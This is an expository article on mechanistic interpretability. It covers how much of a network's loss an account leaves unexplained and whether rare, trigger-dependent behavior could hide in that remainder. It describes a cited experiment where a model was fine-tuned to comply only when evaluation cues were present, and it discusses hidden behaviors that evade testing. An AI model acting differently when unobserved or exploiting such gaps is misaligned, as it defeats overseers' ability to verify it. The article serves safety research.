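# Unexplained residual loss in mechanistic accounts of neural networks, and whether rare behavior can hide in it

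## What a mechanistic account explains and what it leaves over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers take a network apart, propose that certain parts carry out certain steps of a computation, and test the proposal by interfering with those parts. The result is a mechanistic account, a claim about which parts of the network compute what, precise enough that an experiment could refute it. Such accounts usually reproduce only most of a network's performance on a task. The remaining difference between the full network and the account is called the residual.

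A small unexplained remainder is harmless for many purposes, but it is a concern when the purpose is safety. Some researchers hope to learn an AI system's aims from its internals, including aims that ordinary testing would miss. A behavior that appears on very few inputs adds very little to any average, so an account could look nearly complete without explaining that behavior.

### Networks, weights and loss

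A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this layer after layer until the last layer produces an output. The weights stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for each token that might come next.

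Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, are groups of neurons that work on each position separately. Both read from and add to a running total called the residual stream, a term unrelated to the residual discussed above.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, the average penalty for the model's predictions. The usual penalty for language models is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 on the right token gives a penalty of about 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss averages these penalties over some collection of text. That collection, including how often each input appears in it,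 is the evaluation distribution, and a statement about a model's loss holds only for a particular evaluation distribution.

### Working out the mechanism

Engineers design a neural network's training procedure, but they don't write the algorithms the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's weights as implementing these algorithms, which can be strange. One small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, where a person would probably carry digits. Researchers understood this strategy only by studying the trained network.

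Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse-engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. Even choosing the parts is hard. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a label that fits it on one kind of text can be wrong on another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out what a valid mechanistic explanation must do. It has to concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and yield predictions that could fail. A plausible explanation can still be incomplete or wrong. They describe two teams that worked on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but were inconsistent with each other.

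The standard test is ablation, which means replacing part of the network's computation with a value that carries no relevant information and seeing what changes. The simplest version sets an activation to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a network come to depend on the average output of earlier ones, so setting that output to zero is itself a disturbance. They instead used mean ablation, which freezes a part at its average activation over a set of reference inputs. The frozen part still supplies whatever is constant across those inputs, but nothing specific to the current input.

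Researchers can also use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they claim carries out some task. If they are right, the network should still perform the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen.

### A circuit that works with the rest switched off

In the cleanest example to date, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the wiring easier to follow. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss, normally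 0.15 nats, with every node outside the circuit frozen at its mean activation. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right answer. Guessing between the two options would give a loss of 0.69.

One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It includes two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark. With the rest of the network frozen, this circuit still does the task almost perfectly. Removing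 a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduces performance.

By this measure, the account leaves almost nothing unexplained on this task, but it leaves nearly all of the network unexplained. The four components at the center of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 do something that the account of string closing does not cover. Gao and colleagues also found that some nodes keep the same meaning across all of the training text and others do not. OpenAI acknowledges in its less technical summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of what these models compute remain uninterpreted.

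A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), starts from the same gap. A circuit describes what a set of weights does for one task, whereas this paper tries to explain individual weights across all tasks. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers, but not for dense models, where most weights are nonzero. This limitation matters because Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

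In ordinary networks the remainder is larger even on the chosen task. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model not trained to be interpretable, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is giving something away, so that the next word should be "Mary". They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. A circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, with the other heads mean-ablated, reached 87% of the full model's gap, leaving 13% unexplained. There is also an unmeasured remainder, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running throughout and made no claim about what most of them contribute.

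### Why anyone wants this as evidence about goals

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical end. The ability to predict behavior on arbitrary inputs appeals to people who worry about what an AI system is pursuing, because otherwise they have to infer this from the behavior they observe.

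It is hard to infer the goals of any system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that nobody can inspect an AI system's goals directly and that its behavior fits coherent principles only some of the time. One formal proposal counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it is optimizing for something predicts its behavior well. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) apply this definition to a mouse in a maze that may or may not be seeking cheese. If the maze holds no cheese, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that wanders at random behave alike. They raise the case as an objection to the definition, but it is just as much a problem for testing, since observing a system gives no evidence about a goal in situations where the goal doesn't affect its behavior.

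They also doubt that looking inside a network settles the matter. A probe trained to detect "goal-directed" internal states depends on someone's prior choice of examples, and they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. This is a serious objection to any claim of having found "the goal" in a network, but it has less force against the more modest aim of identifying goal-relevant behavior. Behavior is goal-relevant if it would change an informed observer's view of what a system is pursuing, whether or not the network contains a separate object that deserves to be called a goal. If a system gives its operators access to its weights whenever they ask, but blocks them in one unusual circumstance, an observer who learned of the exception would revise their opinion of the system. The observer would not do so on learning that the system misplaces commas in rare sentences,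 even though that quirk is also unexplained.

The trigger is the unusual condition in the input that brings on the behavior, such as a particular phrase, a date, or the absence of any sign that a test is under way.

Behavioral testing is weak at finding behavior that depends on a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million. Ten thousand randomly chosen test inputs then have about a 1% chance of including it, and a tester would need around three million to have a 95% chance. Those figures assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive in use. If the tests never contain the trigger, running more of them will not help.

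Santos-Grueiro (2026), in the single-author preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes the second case. Any evaluation covers a finite set of interactions, and a system's behavior may depend on signals that correlate with being evaluated. Two systems can then produce identical results on everything the evaluator sees and differ elsewhere, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, so that it complied perfectly when the prompt carried explicit signs of evaluation and diverged when the context had the same meaning without those signs. Because he created this condition on purpose, the demonstration shows that standard supervised training can produce such a model, but not how often training does so by accident. He argues that behavioral tests can still bound behavior within the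 tested range, but that going further takes information from beyond a system's inputs and outputs.

Weights seem like the right place to look for rare behavior because they are finite in number and the same on every input. If a network will behave differently when some phrase appears, something in its weights must respond to that phrase, and it is there even if the phrase never comes up.

There is some evidence that studying a mechanism can reveal how a model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned from this mechanism, rather than from sampled failures, that a long enough list would dilute the average and produce the wrong answer. The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models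 of similar ability.

### The part the account does not cover

That success concerned the part of the model they had explained. An account read from the weights avoids the limits of sampling only to the extent that it is complete, and in practice researchers use sampled inputs at every stage of making one. Gao and colleagues found their circuits by pruning against 20 hand-built tasks, and froze the pruned nodes at their average activations over the training data, a method called mean ablation. They hope eventually to find circuits by inspecting the connections alone, and are optimistic about doing this for string closing, where 9 of 41 connections are relevant. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, with another 1,217 from components they had left out of the description, and they judged that tracing it without task data would be difficult. They also warn that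 mean ablation is an imperfect check, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter.

A mechanistic account may therefore miss the same rare behaviors that tests miss, which weakens the main safety reason for wanting one. The account leaves out part of the network, and how much it leaves out is measured as an average over sampled inputs, which may not include the trigger. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioral methods handle badly.

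Whether the remainder could contain goal-relevant behavior depends on how networks implement it. Pursuing a goal may require machinery for planning or tracking the situation that runs on most inputs, in which case an account of the common cases would already include most of it. Or it may require only a small addition that stays inactive until a trigger appears and then redirects abilities the network ordinarily uses. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and the size of the residual does not settle the question.

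How small the residual loss must be to rule out a rare behavior depends on how rare the trigger is, how much the behavior changes the model's predictions when it occurs, and which inputs the researchers averaged over. An average weights each behavior by its frequency, so a behavior that occurs on one input in a million adds only a millionth of its effect on that input. No fixed percentage of recovered performance can therefore serve as a general threshold.

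## How the unexplained share is measured

Researchers measure a residual by comparing a network's loss after an ablation with the loss of the intact network. The result depends on whether they ablate everything outside the account or everything inside it, which values they substitute for the ablated ones, and whether they test only which parts matter or also what each part computes. The same account can look nearly complete under some of these choices and worse than no account at all under others.

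### Keeping the named parts, or removing them

The simplest measures come from a network small enough to test on every possible input. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

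The trained network adds by rotation. It maps each number a to a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The attention and MLP layers use trigonometric identities to combine the points for a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The last layer then gives each candidate answer c a raw score built from cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. The network adds up waves at five key frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak together only at the correct answer.

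The researchers test this account in two ways. For the restricted loss, they keep the five frequencies' contribution to the output scores, along with a constant term, and set everything else to zero. For the excluded loss, they remove only the five frequencies' contribution. If the account is right, the restricted loss should be about as low as the intact network's, and the excluded loss should be high. Both tests are needed because a low restricted loss shows that the five frequencies and the constant term are enough to do the job, but the network could still contain a second mechanism that does the same job. A high excluded loss is evidence against a second mechanism, though it doesn't show that these parts would work alone.

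On the test pairs, the intact network has a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it is almost perfectly certain of the right answer. Nanda and colleagues replaced its output scores, about 1.4 million numbers, with a sum of five cosine waves with five adjustable coefficients. This approximation captured 95% of the variance in the scores, and the loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. In a separate test, keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies halved the intact network's loss. Removing only those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

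### Why removing the rest can lower the loss

Discarding part of the network's output made its loss five times lower, probably because the discarded part was mostly noise, which substantially raises the loss of a network that is already almost always right.

A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to the right answer leading each wrong one by about 20 points of raw score. If the unexplained part of the output adds random errors to that lead, widening it as often as narrowing it, the errors average to zero but the loss still rises. An error that narrows the lead by two points multiplies the loss by about 7.4, while one that widens it by two points can lower the loss by at most its original value. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the loss rises by a factor of e^(σ²/2), so a σ of about 1.8 points would be enough to produce the whole fivefold difference. This is a simplified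 model of the network, but it shows that removing a small amount of noise can produce a large relative improvement.

The same approach gave a very different result on subtraction. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained similar one-layer transformers on several kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. For addition, keeping only the key frequencies halved the loss, much as in the earlier study. Subtraction should work by nearly the same trigonometry, with a − b in place of a + b. But keeping only the key frequencies raised the subtraction network's loss from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of 49% on the right answer.

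To find out what they had removed, Furuta and colleagues split the subtraction network's output scores into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a leftover that their frequency analysis did not capture. Removing only the other frequencies raised the loss about 40-fold, to a still tiny 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Removing only the leftover raised it to 0.56. The network does use frequencies beyond the key ones, but most of the damage came from removing the leftover. In the addition network, removing the leftover had halved the loss.

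Furuta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction network has useful information spread across all the frequencies and even the leftover. They acknowledge that they could not work out exact algorithms for most of the operations they studied. Another possibility is that the analysis borrowed from addition is the wrong way to divide up this network, and that a better one would turn the leftover into something simple. In either case, neither the addition result nor the similarity of the two tasks could have shown whether the unexplained part of the subtraction network was noise.

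### Turning a loss into a percentage

Raw losses are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often convert them into a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − account's loss) / (baseline loss − full model's loss)

The baseline is the loss when nothing is explained. An account that does no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that matches the full model scores 100%. The baseline can be the loss from guessing without looking at the input, the network's loss after an ablation that removes everything of interest, or its loss after shuffling its outputs so that they no longer match the right answers.

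The percentage recovered can hide large differences in loss. For the subtraction network, guessing evenly among 97 answers gives a baseline loss of 4.57. The key frequencies alone recover 84% against that baseline, although the loss they leave is more than five million times higher than the full network's. The effect is even stronger for the 113-number addition network, where even guessing gives a loss of 4.73. An account that multiplied the network's loss by a hundred would still recover 99.9995%, because both losses are close to zero compared with the baseline.

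Scores can also fall below 0% or above 100%. The five-wave approximation scores 100.000004% because its loss is lower than the full network's. A score is negative when the account's loss is higher than the baseline. Because losses are averages, an account can score exactly 100% without matching the network on each input, by doing better on some inputs and worse on others.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues use this score in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, but call it "an arithmetic aid" that is not very meaningful as a fraction. They deliberately compare average losses, because matching the network's full range of outputs would mean explaining its noise as well. Researchers would then have to explain the outputs of an untrained network with random weights, which does nothing interesting.

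### What to put in place of the unexplained parts

The score also depends on how researchers disable the parts outside the account. Zero and mean ablation replace a part's activation with a fixed value. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation the same part produces on another, randomly chosen input. Learned ablation uses a fixed value tuned to minimize the loss.

Chan and colleagues argue for resampling because researchers who say that a part doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the current input. They rarely mean that the network would work just as well without the part, since later parts may well depend on the typical size or spread of its activations. Resampling directly tests whether the activations carry relevant information, because a resampled activation has the usual statistical properties but no connection to the current input.

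They illustrate the difference with an imaginary network of three modules, trained with modules sometimes switched off at random. It normally relies on the first two, but when the second is off, the third takes over and does almost as well. Zero ablation, which replaces the second module's output with zero, would therefore barely change the loss and would support the false claim that the module doesn't matter. If researchers instead fed in the second module's output from a different input, the network would use the wrong information and do much worse.

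Replacing a module's activation with a fixed value can also make the module look more useful or more harmful than it is. For example, a network that predicts a number might happen to give larger answers when one module's activation is set to its average. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the network's predictions are usually too high, and harmful on data where they are usually too low, even though the module could be irrelevant in both cases.

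When a part adds its output directly to the final scores, the ablation methods can be ranked by the loss they give. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss at the average of several sets of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Mean ablation therefore can't give a higher loss than resampling. Learned ablation can't give a higher loss than mean ablation on the data used for tuning, because the mean is one of the values it could have been tuned to. An account that omits such a part will look most complete under learned ablation and least complete under resampling. This ranking isn't guaranteed when the part's output passes through further layers before reaching the final scores.

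Nanda and colleagues tested whether they could ignore a connection that lets information bypass the MLP layer. Setting it to zero raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, and setting it to its average raised the loss to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy did not change, and they decided that the connection was unimportant. That was reasonable for explaining how the network adds, but the connection did carry something that lowered the loss, and its measured contribution depended on how it was ablated.

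Wang and colleagues used mean ablation over a particular set of reference sentences to measure the 87% recovery they reported for their name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small. A different method or reference set could have given a different figure. Researchers who want a worst-case bound can instead use pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the values that hurt performance most.

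### Causal scrubbing

The methods described so far mostly test which parts of a network matter. Researchers usually also have a theory about what those parts compute, which they can test with causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and predicts a label. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, part D checks whether at least one of those conditions holds, and the third number and a further part C don't matter. Now compare the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The first number is greater than 3 in both, so if the hypothesis is right, part A's activation on one input should work just as well in a run on the other. Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps of this sort as the hypothesis allows:

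1. Pick an input at random, called the reference input, and keep its correct label.
2. Starting at the output, work backward through the network. For each part in the hypothesis, pick another random input that has the same value for the feature that the part supposedly computes.
3. Repeat this for the parts that feed into it, each time matching the input chosen in the previous step.
4. For parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, use activations from any random input.
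5. Compute the network's output from this mixture of activations and measure the loss against the reference input's label.

The researchers repeat this many times and average the results. If the hypothesis is correct, the scrubbed network should have about the same loss as the intact one. If a part uses information that the hypothesis leaves out, the swaps scramble that information and the loss usually rises.

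Chan and colleagues say that passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis. The test checks whether inputs that agree on a feature are interchangeable, which is weaker than checking that the network computes the feature as described. Researchers can also rewrite the network's computation into an equivalent form before testing it. The team considers this one of the method's biggest theoretical problems because some rewrites are uninformative. For instance, if a network is perfectly accurate, replacing its loss with the constant zero is technically valid but explains nothing.

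### The parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Based on earlier work, they thought that one attention head in the second layer and one in the third checked that the totals were equal, and that another head in the third layer checked the right-to-left condition. On random strings, the intact network has a loss of 0.0003.

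The baseline is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the strings, which is 4.30. It is high because the network is almost always extremely confident, and a confident answer attached to the wrong string is penalized heavily. Against this baseline, the first version of the account recovered 88%. The team then corrected the account to say that the two heads that compare the totals also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, and the score rose to 93%.

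The error was not apparent from the 88% score. Most strings that fail one check also fail others, so a slightly wrong description of a head can still predict its output most of the time. The team found the error by also looking directly at the heads' outputs on strings that start with a closing parenthesis.

They then added claims to the account about how an earlier head estimates the proportion of opening parentheses and how the later heads use this estimate at each position. The more detailed account recovered only 72%, with a loss of 1.22. Small errors had added up, and this loss was roughly the sum of the losses from testing the account's two halves separately.

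A loss of 1.22 is worse than a program could get by ignoring its input. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573. The table gives each account's score against both baselines. The losses for the two broad accounts are weighted averages of their losses on balanced and unbalanced strings.

| What produces the answers | Loss | Recovered, shuffled baseline (4.30) | Recovered, constant-guess baseline (0.573) |
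|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| First broad account | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Broad account with opening check | 0.30 | 93% | 47% |
| Detailed account | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess of 26% | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |

Against the shuffled baseline, a constant guess scores 87%, only one point below the first broad account. That doesn't make the accounts worthless. The researchers chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, which are very confident. A scrubbed network is about as confident as the original, so it is penalized heavily whenever it is wrong, whereas a constant guess never incurs such a large penalty. The researchers expect that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would make them much better than a constant guess, and they have said they should have reported the comparison alongside their results.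 Still, a reader who saw only "72% recovered" would probably have assumed the account could at least beat a constant guess.

Another result shows that a higher score doesn't always mean a better account. One version of the account, which described how the right-to-left head uses its input at each position, recovered 77%. The head outputs "unbalanced" if it detects a problem anywhere, and the test gave it input from up to 40 different strings at once. Some of these inputs contained signs of a problem that the account did not cover, so the scrubbed network classified nearly everything as unbalanced. The researchers tried two changes, each of which raised the score to 84%. One described more accurately how an earlier head spreads its attention. The other split each position's input into pieces and took the pieces from different strings, which raised the score only because mixing the pieces blurred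 the signs of a problem. The researchers concluded that this second improvement was not legitimate, and suggested letting an adversary who wants to refute the account decide which pieces must stay together.

These tests also left out part of the training data, which mixed random strings with adversarial ones. The researchers ran causal scrubbing only on the random strings, and they noted that explaining the network's performance on the harder, adversarial strings might need a somewhat different account. If the network had a mechanism that it used only on adversarial strings, none of the percentages in the table would reflect it.

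### Activations that never occur naturally

Each of these tests puts the network into a state it did not reach by itself, so researchers may learn little about its normal operation from how it responds. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations for some kind of input fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of an activation at the far right with the vertical coordinate of one at the very top gives a point about 1.41r from the center, well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce unnatural combinations for almost any shape of natural activations, the exception being boxes aligned with the coordinate axes.

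Resampling only partly solves the problem that Chan and colleagues raised about fixed replacements, because activations borrowed from different inputs may never occur together, even though each is natural on its own. Chan and colleagues recognize this, so they don't sample every unimportant part independently. They want the mixture to keep some of the usual correlations, but say they aren't sure which ones matter.

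Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions on real networks and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They emphasize that this doesn't invalidate the methods. If the difference doesn't affect later layers, it does no harm to a claim about the network's overall behavior. But an unnatural activation can switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive. They built a tiny network in which an intervention changes the answer from B to A, as predicted, but in one of two cases it does so through a unit that is never active on natural inputs. When they moved the altered activation back into the natural range for A, the unit became inactive and the answer no longer changed.

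Their second example is closer to the problem of rare behavior. An intervention has the expected effect while a separate signal in the network, which represents the context, is below 0.75. Above that level, the network gives a third answer, C, which it wouldn't give without the intervention until the signal reached 1. An experimenter who tested only low values of the signal would conclude that the intervention was harmless. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change, and say that finding all such changes would require testing every possible context, which isn't feasible.

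In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a training penalty reduced the problem by keeping the altered activations closer to natural ones, without making the intervention less accurate. Smaller departures lower the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't remove it.

### What the remainder may contain

The gap between a network and an account of it can come from noise, damage caused by the test itself, or a mechanism the researchers missed. Researchers usually can't distinguish these from a single loss figure, but they can look for clues.

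If the remainder is noise, removing it should leave the loss unchanged or lower, as in the addition network. An online appendix to *Causal scrubbing* suggests a related approach for activations that mix several features. Researchers rewrite the activation as the features they understand plus an error term, and swap the error term at random between inputs. If the errors have no structure, the average loss should stay about the same. If other parts of the network have learned to compensate for the errors, swapping the errors breaks the compensation and the loss rises, so the account has to describe the compensation too.

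If the remainder comes from the test, it should change when researchers switch between reasonable ablation methods or change which activations they sample together. The jump from 77% to 84% in the parenthesis checker was such a change.

A missed mechanism is the case that matters most for safety, and there is evidence of one in the parenthesis checker. The team found preliminary signs that a head they had treated as unimportant could detect some unbalanced strings and pass this information to another head. This probably accounts for some of their unexplained loss. They knew to look for the mechanism because it was active on ordinary test strings and leaving it out raised the average loss.

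A mechanism that works on only some inputs is easier to miss. The addition network had one early in training, because it memorized the training pairs before it learned to add. To distinguish memorization from addition, Nanda and colleagues measured the excluded loss on the training pairs. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, since removing the five frequencies did little harm to a network that had stored the answers. The network's loss on unseen pairs was high. A researcher who had tested the remainder only on unseen pairs would have found nothing useful in it, although it was producing nearly all of the network's correct answers on the training pairs, which made up 30% of the total.

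## How much rare behavior fits inside a residual of a given size

Those memorized answers were easy to detect because they covered so many of the inputs. The room a residual leaves for a rarer behavior depends on how often the behavior appears and how much leaving it out raises an account's loss when it does appear.

### Frequency times cost

Suppose a language model does something unusual on a fraction p of the tokens in the evaluation distribution, and a mechanistic account omits this behavior. On those tokens, the account's loss is c nats higher than the model's. If the account does no better than the model on any other token, the average gap between them must be at least p × c. A residual r, meaning the account's average loss minus the model's, therefore excludes the behavior only if

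r < p × c

The same condition applies to the percentage of loss recovered. If R is the fraction recovered and G is the baseline's loss minus the full model's loss, the residual is (1 − R) × G, and the account excludes the behavior only if

1 − R < p × c / G

Suppose the baseline gap G is 5 nats and the cost c is 10 nats. A cost this severe arises, for instance, when the model is almost certain of the next token and the account gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

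| Loss recovered | Residual (nats per token) | How often a 10-nat behavior could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 token in 20 |
| 98% | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 1 in 200 (0.5%) |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.0005 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99.9998% | 0.00001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If an account recovers 99% of the loss, the model could still behave drastically differently from the account on one token in 200. To rule out such a difference on one token in a million, the account would have to recover more than 99.9998% of the loss.

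A behavior that affects one user in a thousand may add a large error on only about one token in a million. Suppose a chat assistant's conversations run to about 1,000 tokens, and a trigger that appears in one conversation in a thousand makes the assistant refuse a request it would normally carry out. The account may be badly wrong about the token where the refusal begins. After that, the refusal is already in the text, so the account can predict the rest about as well as the model can. That leaves about one badly predicted token per thousand conversations, or one in a million tokens.

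Subtle behaviors are harder to exclude than drastic ones, because c is smaller. Suppose a hidden tendency raises the chance that a model recommends a particular product from 1% to 2%. Missing this adds only about 0.004 nats of loss, on average, each time the choice comes up. At 99% recovery the residual is 0.05 nats, more than twelve times as large, so it could hide the tendency even if the choice came up at every token. With the same baseline, excluding the tendency in that case would require more than 99.92% recovery.

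### When gains on some inputs hide losses on others

The inequality assumes that the account never predicts better than the model. A hidden behavior can easily break this assumption, because the text in an evaluation set usually comes from people, not from the model. If a trigger makes the model predict something that the text doesn't contain, the model's loss goes up, and an account that omits the behavior predicts the text better than the model does. The omission then lowers the account's average loss and can offset the loss added by a mistake elsewhere.

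*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post that tries the method on small hand-built programs whose workings are known, gives two examples of this kind of cancellation. In one, the input is a pair of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The program always returns the first bit, which is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. To test this, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and picks the first at random, so the program's answer becomes random but is still right half the time. The average error stays at 0.5, and the hypothesis passes the test. However, the original program is always right when the second bit is 0 and always wrong when it is 1, whereas the scrubbed program is right half the time in both cases.

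That program does no better than chance, so the post adds a more realistic example. The program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either +1 or −1, but it mistakenly adds 2 to every total, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it with the last entry of a random list. A quarter of the time this turns a +1 into a −1, which cuts the error to 0. Another quarter of the time it turns a −1 into a +1, which raises the error to 4. The rest of the time the error stays at 2. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random answers, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

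Cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly, because a wrong account can then more easily get a lower loss than the model by luck. This is always possible with language models, because text is partly unpredictable and even the best model has a substantial loss.

The problem also occurs in real networks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for predicting the right name. The circuit matches the model well on average, but it scores below 0% or above 100% on many single prompts, and these errors largely cancel out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns more generally that aggregate scores can hide such errors.

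*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. It scores circuits on a million random pairs of prompts, where one prompt supplies the input and the other supplies replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. The worst prompts for the name circuit look ordinary, and the full model answers them correctly, but the circuit very confidently repeats the wrong person's name or takes a name from the other prompt. A circuit for choosing a number greater than an earlier one did much better. Its top answers were acceptable even on its ten worst inputs. An average alone would not have revealed this difference between the circuits' worst cases.

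Percentages are a poor way to report results for single inputs, though, because they divide by the baseline gap on that input, which can be close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit whose unfaithfulness on a single prompt (lower is better) rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 when the researchers allowed more connections. They suspect that tiny denominators cause some of these jumps. An extreme percentage on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a missed mechanism, and a gap in nats is easier to interpret.

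Researchers can avoid cancellation by comparing the account's predictions directly with the model's, usually using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position in a text, the KL divergence is how much higher the account's loss would be than the model's, on average, if the next token were sampled from the model. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. If a trigger makes the model refuse with 90% probability where the account predicts a refusal with 0.1% probability, the divergence is at least 5.89 nats, whichever token comes next in the evaluation text.

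Markov's inequality gives the bound without any assumption about the other inputs. If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches c can't exceed its average divided by c. If the average KL divergence is 0.05 nats, the account can differ from the model by 10 nats or more on at most 0.5% of tokens. The frequencies in the table above hold for any account whose average KL divergence equals the residual shown.

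Readers of *Practical Pitfalls* disagreed in the comments about whether KL divergence is the right measure. Some defended average loss because, as Chan and colleagues had argued, a stricter comparison would also penalize an account for leaving out noise. Others replied that a part of the network with no net effect on the test data might matter a great deal on other data, so any change in the outputs is a sign that the account is missing something.

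The case for KL divergence is stronger when the goal is to rule out rare behavior, because unexplained noise only loosens the bound, whereas cancellation in a loss difference can make it false. The bound can still be too loose to be useful. If noise alone contributes 0.05 nats per token, an average KL divergence can't exclude any 10-nat behavior rarer than one token in 200, however good the rest of the account is.

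### Triggers that the test inputs don't contain

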